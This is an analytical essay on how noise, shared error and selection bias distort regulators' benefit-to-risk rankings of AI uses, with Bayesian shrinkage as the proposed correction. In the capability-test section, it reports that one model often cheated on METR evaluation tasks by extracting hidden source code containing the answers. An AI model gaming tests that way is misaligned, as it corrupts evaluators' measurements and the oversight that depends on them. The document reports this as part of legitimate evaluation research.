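Noise and common error can occur together. Suppose the regulator chooses from the large pool again, with a budget of a twentieth of the pool's true risk, and the total error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If all of the error is noise, the true total risk of the chosen uses is about 7 times the budget. If three-quarters of the error variance is common instead, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the true total is about 4 times the budget when the common error is zero. The common error has a standard deviation of 0.87 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 7. If it makes every risk look 7 times too small, the true total is about 12 times the budget. If it makes every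 risk look 7 times too large, the true total is still about 1.2 times the budget, because the regulator still picks the uses with the lowest estimates.

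## How uncertain the estimates for AI uses are

The examples so far mostly assumed noise of about one order of magnitude in the risk estimates. Nobody appears to have measured the actual noise in estimates for AI uses. Measuring it would require several independent teams to assess the same list of uses, or true values to compare the estimates with. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as how widely forecasters disagree and how precisely an experiment can measure AI's contribution to a danger.

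### Disagreement among forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A mistake about what one model can do would be shared by the risk estimates for all of that model's biological uses.

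Individual answers differed widely in the institute's later survey. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent. But a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more, so even the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

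Forecasters can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may be answering different questions. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent on average, while forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the same period. These estimates differ at least 60-fold, but both could be right, because the expert study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe and one of the tournaments required 800 million.

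Agreement among experts doesn't show that their estimates are accurate either. The average of 21.5 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent, which describes how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts all share a mistaken assumption, the true value can lie far outside that interval.

Disagreement among assessors adds noise to a ranking when different people assess different uses. If a pessimist assesses vaccine design and an optimist assesses the search for software flaws, the difference in their outlooks gives flaw search an unwarranted advantage. If one panel assesses both, its general outlook shifts both estimates and becomes common error. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records participants' concern that experts are scarce and that few know both AI development and the various risk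 domains. The same few people might therefore assess many uses, which would reduce the noise, but their shared mistakes could affect the whole list.

### A forecast that researchers could check

Forecasts of catastrophe can rarely be checked, but Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the result of an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others also had leading language models with the safety filters switched off. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

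The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of people with language models to succeed, and 12 percent of those without. Only four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, so their underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. The range for the internet-only group is similar and includes the forecast of 12 percent. So the forecasters were most clearly wrong about the group with language models, where they expected five times as many successes as there were.

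Superforecasters came closest; their medians were 16 percent with language models and 8 percent without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent. Since every group's median was too high, adding more experts of the same kinds would not have fixed the problem. In a ranking of AI uses, all the uses whose risk depends on what novices can do would share this error. One experiment can't show that forecasters systematically overrate AI. Parry and colleagues mention that AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' expectations, which is an error in the opposite direction.

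Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of answers narrowed. Some of that narrowing was presumably due to the new evidence, but some may have come from forecasters moving their estimates toward the group's. If the group is wrong, this makes the estimates look more reliable without making them more accurate.

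### What the experiment says about added risk

The experiment's result is uncertain because so few people finished. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A larger trial would reduce this noise. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. The estimated uplift for a typical task was 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

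The risk budget counts only added risk, which makes these ranges wider than they may look. If the danger from novices is proportional to their success rate, an uplift of 1.42 adds 42 percent to the existing danger, while the upper limit of 2.62 adds 162 percent, almost four times as much. At the lower limit of 0.74, the danger falls by 26 percent. An assessor who entered the main result of 0.79 would record language models as a protection against biological attacks, and the regulator would allow them without comparing them to anything.

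An assessor also has to decide which result to use. Language models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. People with language models were also ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A developer could quote the trial's main result, and a critic could quote any of the others. If developers choose the result, their choice introduces selection bias before the regulator compares any uses.

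The experiment tested models from mid-2025. If newer models help novices more, every risk estimate that still relies on this trial will be systematically too low. The forecasters expected some increase. After seeing the result, they gave a median prediction that 11 percent of people with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2030.

### Models of AI misuse

A risk model breaks an attack into parts and estimates each one, instead of estimating a single overall probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Experts estimate how AI changes each factor and give a range for it. The researchers then draw random values from those ranges to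 get a distribution for the total damage.

Nine human experts in cybersecurity made estimates for one of the risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Language models playing the part of experts made estimates for all nine risk models. Where both had made estimates, the probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the language models' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models' estimate.

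Nobody knows whether the people's or the language models' figures are closer to the truth. If the language models' figures are too low and a regulator uses them for every AI use, the systematic bias will leave the ranking mostly intact but let too many uses into the budget. If the regulator uses people for some assessments and language models for others, the difference becomes noise, and the uses assessed by language models could look more than ten times safer just because of who assessed them.

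The uncertainty within the human estimates was also large. A few very high values pulled the mean of the distribution built from them above its 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is that high only if the standard deviation is more than about 0.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of four. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

In two of the nine models, the AI systems of the time appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other was an artefact of the two sets of estimates having different shapes. The estimates of risk without AI were often lopsided, and the language models replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ranges that had a lower mean.

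The experts' stated ranges were an unreliable guide to who was likely to be wrong. People whose estimates are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38 among the nine experts, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, and had apparently ignored that value.

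Biological risks are probably even harder to estimate than cybersecurity risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of known flaws, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. If so, the risk estimate for vaccine design is noisier than the one for flaw search.

### Tests of what a system can do

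The results of capability tests can depend heavily on how the testers treat the data, even though these tests seem more objective. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the system completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so METR calculated its time horizon in three ways.

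| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. The intervals in each row mostly reflect noise. The noise gets worse when METR discards the cheating attempts, because that leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

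The difference between the rows is harder to classify as common error or noise. It would be common error if every system cheated equally often, because changing the rule would then shift all their scores together. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The choice of rule therefore changes this system's score more than the others', and the extra change acts as noise when systems are compared.

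A longer time horizon also doesn't directly imply more risk. METR relied on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the system's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible way to handle a bad measurement, but it would make a use's risk estimate depend partly on evidence from the system's developer.

### Benefits

Benefit estimates also depend on what assessors count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Counting activity instead of releases could therefore make a coding tool's estimated benefit six times as large, a difference of 0.8 orders of magnitude.

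If the goal is finished software but every assessor counts coding activity, they will overestimate the benefits of all coding uses, which is a systematic bias. If some assessors count activity and others count releases, the differences between their estimates are noise. A regulator can remove most of that noise by requiring everyone to use the same measure, and it can check the estimates later because releases are easy to count. Both remedies work less well for estimates of catastrophic risk.

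### How much noise that leaves

The table converts the reported ranges into standard deviations, treating each quantity as lognormal.

| Quantity | Reported range | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak risk in 2028, all forecasters | 0.005% to 1% (middle half) | 1.7 |
| Outbreak risk in 2028, the fifth who best predicted the experiment | 0.01% to 0.725% (middle half) | 1.4 |
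| Effect of language models on finishing the core sequence | 0.24 to 2.62 times (95%) | 0.26 |
| Pooled effect on a typical laboratory task | 0.74 to 2.62 times (95%) | 0.14 |
| Time horizon, cheating counted as failure | 5 to 40 hours (95%) | 0.23 |
| Time horizon, cheating discarded | 13 to 11,400 hours (95%) | 0.75 |

Most of the small uncertainties are in quantities that researchers measured, and the largest are in judgements about catastrophe. Better experiments will therefore improve the inputs to a risk estimate more than the estimate itself, which also depends on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do.

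Only some of those judgements add noise to the ranking. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies four factors, as in the cyberattack models, and each has an independent error of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The variances add, so the total error is 1.0 orders of magnitude. If three of the factors, such as the number of attackers, are the same for every use on the list, their combined error of 0.87 shifts every risk estimate equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Only the fourth factor's error of 0.5 adds noise.

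A reasonable guess from this evidence is that the noise in risk estimates is 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The lower end fits similar uses that one panel assesses together, and the upper end fits very different uses that separate teams assess. The evidence is too thin to rule out values outside that range.

### A simulated ranking of existential risks

titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) assumes even more noise. The post simulates someone who estimates how likely each of 100 threats is to wipe out humanity, then ranks them. The true risks start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, under which threats above any given level of danger become ten times rarer when that level is ten times higher. The estimates have noise of two orders of magnitude, so about a third of them are wrong by more than a factor of 100.

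Across thousands of simulated rankings, the top-ranked threat typically appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, when its true chance was about 1 in a million. The median overstatement was a factor of about 60,000.

The general formula for expected disappointment gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. The true risks have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so with 100 threats the expected overstatement is 4.9 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 80,000. With ten threats, both the formula and the simulation give a factor of about 1,000. The result therefore follows from the assumptions, and its relevance depends on whether they are realistic.

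The model takes its noise figure from the spread of answers in expert surveys, so it treats disagreement as error. titotal acknowledges that the real errors could be larger than the spread. Forecasters in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. The tournament paid participants for persuading one another, yet few changed their minds. This shows that the disagreement was hard to resolve, but not how far the average answer was from the truth.

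titotal considers the power law the most doubtful assumption. Earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow such laws, but those laws compare large and small events of one kind. The simulation applies one to threats as different as asteroids and engineered pandemics. Nobody can check this against data on human extinction.

### Replies to the simulation

A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the true risks in the simulation lie almost entirely within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors span a factor of about 100 million, and thought this fully explained the result. titotal reran the model with a power law that allows much larger differences between threats, and reduced the noise from 2 to 1.5. The median overstatement was still more than 100-fold.

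With noise of one order of magnitude and the same wider spread of threats, the overstatement falls to about 14-fold. The figure of 60,000 therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can verify, though there is some overstatement under any plausible assumptions.

dan.pandori conceded that he had little evidence for smaller errors, but argued that combining many people's estimates reduces them. This works only for errors that differ from person to person. If everyone overrates the same threat for the same reason, averaging their answers doesn't help. Such an error is shared among people but not among threats, so it still distorts the ranking in the same way as noise.

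titotal suspects that this happened with AI: an early community overrated the danger, and its members passed the mistake on to later researchers. Another commenter, Jack_S, replied that many people identified the danger independently, often before anyone had put numbers on it or compared it with other threats. He also objected that the model leaves out threats with a truly high probability and gives assessors no way to learn from evidence.

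Jack_S has the stronger argument. The simulation shows what would happen if people had picked AI as the highest of 100 noisy estimates, but it isn't evidence that they did. titotal answers that people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because someone once ranked AI as a serious threat. That makes some selection likely, but a person who has since studied the evidence on AI directly may have corrected much of the original error.

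The version of the model most relevant to AI uses has 50 well-understood threats, whose estimates have noise of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative threats, whose estimates have noise of two. The most dangerous-looking speculative threat typically appeared 175 times as dangerous as the most dangerous-looking well-understood one, but the well-understood threat was actually four times as dangerous. The commenter MaxReith concluded that picking the highest estimate can be wrong in such a case.

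### The safe end of the list

titotal's model is about threats at the top of a list of dangers, whose risks are overstated. A regulator who ranks AI uses by benefit-to-risk ratio favours the other end of such a list, where risks are understated.

In titotal's original model, the lowest-ranked of the 100 threats would typically appear to have a risk of about 3 in a trillion, when its true risk is about 2 in 10 million. Its risk is understated by a factor of about 70,000, and the top-ranked threat's risk is overstated by a similar factor.

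The errors at the two ends of the list differ more under the rerun's milder assumptions, with the top threat overstated about 300-fold and the lowest-ranked one understated about 3,000-fold. Under the power law, a few threats really are far more dangerous than the rest, so a very high estimate is sometimes roughly right. No threat in the model has a true risk below 1 in 10 million, so any estimate far below that must be too low. Changing the assumptions to answer dan.pandori's objection therefore reduces the error much less at the low-risk end of the list, which is the end the regulator uses.

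AI uses may not follow this pattern. Reading medical scans might add almost no risk of catastrophe, and if many uses are that safe, some extremely low estimates will be right. How much the estimates for the selected uses understate their risks then depends on how widely the true risks vary among the safest uses, which is even harder to find out than how widely they vary among the most dangerous ones.

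Estimates of AI risk can be too high in general, as titotal's argument might suggest, and still be too low for the uses at the top of the regulator's list. Accepting the argument is therefore not enough reason to relax the regulator's limit. Suppose a shared error makes every risk estimate ten times too high, while selection alone would make the estimate for the chosen use 30 times too low, as in the earlier example with 20 uses. The chosen use is then still about three times as dangerous as estimated.

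## Correcting estimates by Bayesian shrinkage

If assessors estimate that a use is a hundred times safer than others of its kind, it may really be safer, or they may have missed something. Bayesian shrinkage estimates how much of the difference to believe. It moves every estimate toward the average of its class, and moves noisy estimates further than precise ones. Smith and Winkler recommend it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their advice that decision makers treat an analysis as uncertain evidence and combine it with what they would have expected beforehand.

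### The formula

Suppose the logarithms of the true risks in a class of uses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The corrected value on the logarithmic scale is then

corrected value = class average + w × (estimate − class average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences between uses. If the estimates are exact, σ is zero and w is one, so the correction leaves them unchanged. If all the uses are equally risky, τ and w are both zero, so every corrected value equals the class average.

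The formula is a weighted average of two guesses about the same risk. The first is the estimate, which has variance σ². The second is the class average, which differs from a particular use's true risk by an amount with variance τ². Weighting each guess in proportion to its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, gives w.

In an invented example, a class of uses has a median risk of 100 in a million a year and a τ of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Assessors estimate the risk of one use at 1 in a million a year, with noise of 1.0 orders of magnitude. The weight on the estimate is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The estimate is two orders of magnitude below the class median, so the corrected value is only 0.4 orders of magnitude below it, or about 40 in a million.

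Shrinkage raises unusually low risk estimates and lowers unusually high ones. For a use in the same class, an estimate of 10,000 in a million would fall to about 250 in a million. A safety margin, by contrast, raises every estimate. But a regulator that ranks uses by benefit-to-risk ratio mostly allows those with low risk estimates, so most of the corrections that affect its decisions are upward.

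Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distributions. For now, assume the regulator knows the class average, the true spread and the noise.

### Why the expected disappointment disappears

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. In the proof, V is the whole set of estimates, μ is a use's true value, and m is its posterior mean, the average of μ given V. The regulator chooses a use, k, based on V.

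1. Fix the estimates. The regulator's rule then picks one particular use, so k and its posterior mean m(k) are both fixed.
2. Given those estimates, the average true value of that use is m(k), because that is the definition of a posterior mean. The average of μ(k) − m(k) is therefore zero.
3. The same is true for every possible set of estimates, so the average of μ(k) − m(k) over all of them is also zero.

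The last step uses the law of iterated expectation, under which an overall average equals the average of the averages within each group.

The estimates in the optimizer's curse theorem are also unbiased, but only in the sense that they are right on average among uses with the same true value. The regulator knows the estimates and not the true values when it decides, so to avoid the curse it needs values that are right on average among uses with the same estimates, as posterior means are. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of proper conditioning.

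If the model is right, choosing the best of the corrected estimates doesn't bring back the optimizer's curse. The corrected estimates still contain errors, but someone who knows all the estimates can't predict the direction of those errors, so choosing by the estimates can't favour errors in one direction. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had objected that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem.

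The proof works for any rule that relies only on the estimates, including one that allows several uses. If μ and m refer to risk, the expected true total risk of the allowed uses equals the sum of their posterior means. A regulator who keeps that sum within the risk budget will therefore stay within it on average, although the true total can exceed the budget in a particular case.

In the earlier example, twenty uses each had a true risk of 10 in a million, and the regulator allowed ten of them because their estimates were ten times too low. The true risks don't vary, so w is zero. A regulator who knew the class average would enter 10 in a million for every use and allow only one.

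Choosing the use with the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as any other choice based on the same estimates, because a use's posterior mean is its expected true value given those estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds this argument because Smith and Winkler don't explicitly address the point.

A regulator whose model has a very large τ would hardly shrink the estimates, so it would choose almost exactly as if it had used the raw ones, which disappoint. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that this doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof averages over the actual distribution of true values. If uses really differ as much as the model assumes, noise rarely changes which one ranks first, but if they don't, the model is wrong and the guarantee fails.

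Shrinkage can remove most of the error even when the assumed spread of true risks is wrong. Suppose a regulator picks the use with the lowest risk estimate among twenty equally beneficial ones. The true risks have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the estimates have noise of 1.0. Without correction, the estimated risk of the chosen use is typically too low by a factor of about 47. If the regulator shrinks the estimates but believes the spread is 1.0, it uses a weight of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.2, and the estimate is still too low by a factor of about 4. If it believes the spread is 0.25, it uses a weight of 0.06, and the estimate is about twice too high.

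### Dawid's puzzle

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but the shrinkage formula doesn't contain that number. A use estimated at 1 in a million gets the same correction whether the regulator picked it from a thousand candidates or assessed it alone. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this feature of Bayesian inference in 1994. Once an analyst has taken all the data into account, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether they chose a quantity in advance or because its estimate stood out.

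Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the puzzle with a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, he generated ten true values with a variance of 1 and ten estimates with a noise variance of 4. In half the runs he kept one option at random, and in the other half the option with the highest estimate. He then fitted a line predicting true values from estimates. The formula gives a slope of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and Senn found slopes of 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the selected ones.

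The selected options needed larger corrections only because their estimates were higher. Shrinkage removes a fixed fraction, 1 − w, of an estimate's distance from the class average. With more options, the highest estimate tends to be further from that average, so shrinkage removes more from it. Averaged over many decisions, this amount equals the expected disappointment. A regulator that shrinks its estimates and then subtracts an allowance for selection would correct the same error twice.

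Senn explains that anyone who can write down the prior already knows the whole population of true values. The other nine options are a random sample from that population, so they provide no information about the tenth.

In practice, a regulator wouldn't know the class average exactly. Senn therefore added a level to the model to treat the average as uncertain and infer it partly from the options' estimates. In this hierarchical model, the correction for one option depends on the estimates for the others.

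In his numerical example, the overall prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The highest estimate is 3 and the others average 1. If the class average is known to be 0, the highest estimate shrinks to 2. If it is uncertain and there are ten options, the answer depends on how much of the prior variance lies between members of the class:

| Share of prior variance within the class | Corrected value of the highest estimate |
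|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 2.0 |

When members of the class barely differ, the nine lower estimates are strong evidence that the tenth is too high. This evidence is weaker when members differ more, and the other estimates can then raise the corrected value because they suggest the class average is above 0.

A regulator assessing ten biological tools could use the same reasoning. If nine look dangerous and the tenth looks very safe, the nine are a reason to doubt the tenth estimate, and a stronger one if the tools are similar. But Senn notes that once the analyst has accounted for the other estimates, it doesn't matter whether the estimate in question is the highest.

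Senn found the dependence on the prior disturbing. An analyst who has studied only one class can't learn from the data how much classes differ, and has to estimate this from earlier experience. The Bayesian answer to Dawid's puzzle is logically sound, but it relies on knowledge that someone regulating uses of AI may not have.

### From median risk to mean risk

Converting the corrected logarithm of a risk back into a probability gives the median, so the true risk is equally likely to be higher or lower, but a risk budget requires the mean.

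Suppose a far better-informed assessment would put a use's risk at either 1 or 99 in a million, with equal probability. On present knowledge, the probability that the use causes a catastrophe is the average of the two, 50 in a million. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale is about 10 in a million, because a tenfold error counts the same on that scale whether it adds 9 in a million to the risk or 90.

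Another advantage of means is that the expected total risk of several uses is the sum of their expected risks, even if the errors are correlated. Medians generally don't add in this way.

If the remaining uncertainty about the logarithm of a risk is normal with standard deviation s, in orders of magnitude, then

mean risk = median risk × exp[(2.303 × s)² / 2].

The number 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The formula holds because the average of exp(tZ) is exp(t²/2) when Z is a standard normal variable. The mean is 1.3 times the median when s is 0.3, 1.9 times when s is 0.5, and 14 times when s is 1.0.

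After shrinkage, the remaining variance s² is τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²), which is smaller than both τ² and σ² because the prior and the estimate each contribute information. In the earlier example with a class median of 100 in a million, s² is 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.2. The mean risk after shrinkage is therefore 1.7 times the median, or 68 in a million compared with 40.

The table shows how the correction depends on noise when assessors estimate a use from this class at 1 in a million.

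| Noise (orders of magnitude) | Weight w | Corrected median (per million) | Corrected mean (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 40 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 63 | 115 |

With noise of 1.5, the expected risk is higher than the class median, even though the assessors estimated the use's risk at a hundredth of that median. The class mean, 194 in a million, is a somewhat fairer comparison. The assessors' estimate lowers the expected risk from that mean to 115 in a million, which is a small reduction given the hundredfold difference they found.

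Using the mean can also reverse the order of two uses. A use with a median of 5 in a million and an s of 1.0 has a mean of 71 in a million. A use with a median of 20 in a million and an s of 0.3 has a mean of 25 in a million. The first is probably safer, but because it might be very dangerous, it would take up almost three times as much of the budget.

### When the safer-looking use is more dangerous

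Shrinkage matters most when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose two uses, A and B, have equal benefits and belong to the same class as before, with a median risk of 100 in a million and a true spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Assessors know little about A and have studied B closely.

| | Use A | Use B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk (per million) | 1 | 10 |
| Noise (orders of magnitude) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
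| Weight w | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Corrected median (per million) | 40 | 18 |
| Corrected mean (per million) | 68 | 22 |

A's expected risk is about three times B's, even though A looks ten times safer. If the model is right, the chance that A is more dangerous than B is about 74 percent.

A lower estimate of A's risk would hardly help, since assessors would have to estimate it at about 1 in 280 million to bring A's expected risk down to B's. Reducing the noise would help much more. With noise of 0.3, the original estimate of 1 in a million would give A an expected risk of 4 in a million.

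A regulator with a risk budget of 11 in a million would allow both uses based on the raw estimates. But their expected risks total 90 in a million, and each use alone would exceed the budget.

These figures depend on B's noise being only 0.3. The evidence suggests that most AI estimates are noisier than that, so B would have to be unusually well understood. With noise of 0.5, B's expected risk would be 44 in a million, still lower than A's.

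Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the same kind of reversal with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but dice rolls have shifted their labels by up to 19 coins, and the highest of these reads 60. Someone who believes the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

### Reversals when all uses are equally noisy

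If the regulator ranks uses of one class by a single quantity and all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the order, because every estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward the class average. Among Kettunen and Salo's 40 projects, where w is one half, the highest estimate falls from 13.9 to 12.0 and the lowest rises from 5.5 to 7.7, but the ten highest-ranked projects remain the same.

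Shrinkage has a different result for a benefit-to-risk ratio because the ratio combines two quantities. In the earlier example with 20 uses, the risk estimates were much noisier than the benefit estimates, so the weights are 0.74 for benefit and 0.2 for risk for every use.

Suppose one of those uses, C, has an average benefit estimate and a tenth of the average risk. Another, D, has three times the average benefit and an average risk.

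| | Use C | Use D |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio, relative to a typical use | 10 | 3 |
| Corrected benefit, relative to a typical use | 1 | 2.2 |
| Corrected risk, relative to a typical use | 0.63 | 1 |
| Corrected ratio, relative to a typical use | 1.6 | 2.2 |

C has the highest raw ratio, but D ranks first after correction. Using means instead of medians doesn't change the order, because the remaining uncertainty is the same for every use and so multiplies all the ratios by the same factor.

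After shrinkage, a tenfold lower risk estimate raises the ratio only as much as a benefit estimate 1.9 times higher. A regulator that shrinks the ratio as a whole doesn't account for this, because applying the same weight to every ratio leaves the ranking unchanged. It needs to shrink the benefit and risk estimates separately and then divide.

Separate corrections also lead to better choices. In the 20-use example, the use ranked first by the corrected ratio has a true ratio 8.0 times that of a typical use, compared with 5.5 times when ranking by the raw ratio and 6.3 times when ranking by benefit alone. Most of the 8.0-fold difference comes from benefit, since the top use typically has 5.1 times the usual benefit, while its risk is lower than usual by a factor of 1.6.

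When the errors in the benefit and risk estimates are correlated, each estimate contains information about the other. Kettunen and Salo give the general formula, which replaces w with a matrix of weights calculated from the covariances of the true values and of the errors. If the correlation between the two errors is −0.5 in the 20-use example, a tenfold higher benefit estimate raises the corrected risk estimate by about 24 percent, because it is a sign that the assessors may have been too favourable to the use and underestimated its risk.

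### Expected benefit divided by expected risk

After correcting its estimates, a regulator still has to choose whether to calculate the ratio by averaging the possible values of benefit divided by risk or by dividing expected benefit by expected risk. Only the second method is right for a budget that limits expected risk.

Suppose use E has a benefit of 10 billion dollars a year and a risk that is equally likely to be 1 or 99 in a million. Use F has the same benefit and a risk known to be 5 in a million.

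| | Use E | Use F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk (per million) | 50 | 5 |
| Average of possible ratios | 5.05 | 2 |
| Expected benefit divided by expected risk | 0.2 | 2 |

E ranks first by the average of the possible ratios. But E alone would use up a risk budget of 50 in a million and yield 10 billion dollars, while ten uses like F would fit within the same budget and together yield 100 billion.

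The average ratio is misleading because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that E's risk is only 1 in a million. In that case the ratio is very high, but the benefit is still only 10 billion dollars. If the risk is 99 in a million, the ratio is close to zero, and making that risk ten times higher would hardly change the average.

The regulator wants the largest total expected benefit within a fixed budget of total expected risk. Both totals are sums over the allowed uses, so the argument for ranking by ratio when benefits and risks are known also works with their expected values. The ratio is then a use's expected benefit divided by its expected risk, which is the expected benefit it adds per unit of the budget. This holds even if benefit and risk are correlated, because the correlation doesn't affect either total.

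Averaging the ratio was correct in the earlier bednet example because the donor spends a fixed sum and gets more nets if nets turn out to be cheap. A regulator can't fix the amount of risk this way. It allows a use at a certain scale, and if the true risk is lower than expected, the public gets the same benefit at less risk. The average ratio would be right only if the regulator could expand the use until its true risk reached a set amount, which would require knowing the true risk.

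The two calculations differ more as uncertainty about risk grows. When the benefit is known and the risk is lognormal, the average ratio exceeds the correct one by a factor of exp[(2.303 × s)²]. This factor is 2.9 for use A, where s² is 0.2, and about 200 when s² is 1.0. Uncertainty about risk raises the average ratio and lowers the correct one, so a regulator who averages ratios would reward developers for leaving the risk of their uses poorly understood.

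### Estimates that are too extreme

The formula assumes that the regulator knows how noisy each estimate is. If the regulator doesn't know, an extreme estimate is also evidence that the assessment was unreliable.

Denrell and Liu studied a similar problem involving performance and ability in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). *A normative theory of luck* explains that, in their model, exceptional success tends to happen in settings where early success strongly reinforces itself and luck can outweigh merit. The most successful people can therefore be less able, on average, than people who did moderately well.

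Suppose the median risk for a class of AI uses is again 100 in a million, and the true risks have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Half of the assessments are careful, with noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and half are careless, with noise of 1.5. The regulator can't tell which is which, but it can calculate the chance that an assessment was careful from how often each kind produces an estimate of that size. It can then average the two corrected risks, weighting each by the chance that it applies.

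| Estimated risk (per million) | Chance that the assessment was careful | Expected risk (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 136 |
| 32 | 66% | 88 |
| 10 | 43% | 91 |
| 1 | 2% | 113 |
| 0.1 | less than 0.1% | 91 |

A use estimated at 1 in a million has a higher expected risk than one estimated at 10 in a million. Careful assessors almost never report a figure as low as 1 in a million, so the estimate nearly always comes from a careless assessment and provides little information about the use. The expected risk is lower for an estimate of 0.1 in a million than for 1 in a million, because even a careless estimate contains some information, but it is still no lower than for an estimate of 10 in a million.

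A stricter limit on individual uses can raise the average expected risk of the uses it allows. If the regulator allowed every use estimated below 32 in a million, their expected risk would average 95 in a million. Lowering the cutoff to 10 would raise the average to 103, because it would exclude more of the carefully assessed uses. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar pattern in a model of skill, where the average skill of those who survive selection may rise at first but eventually falls.

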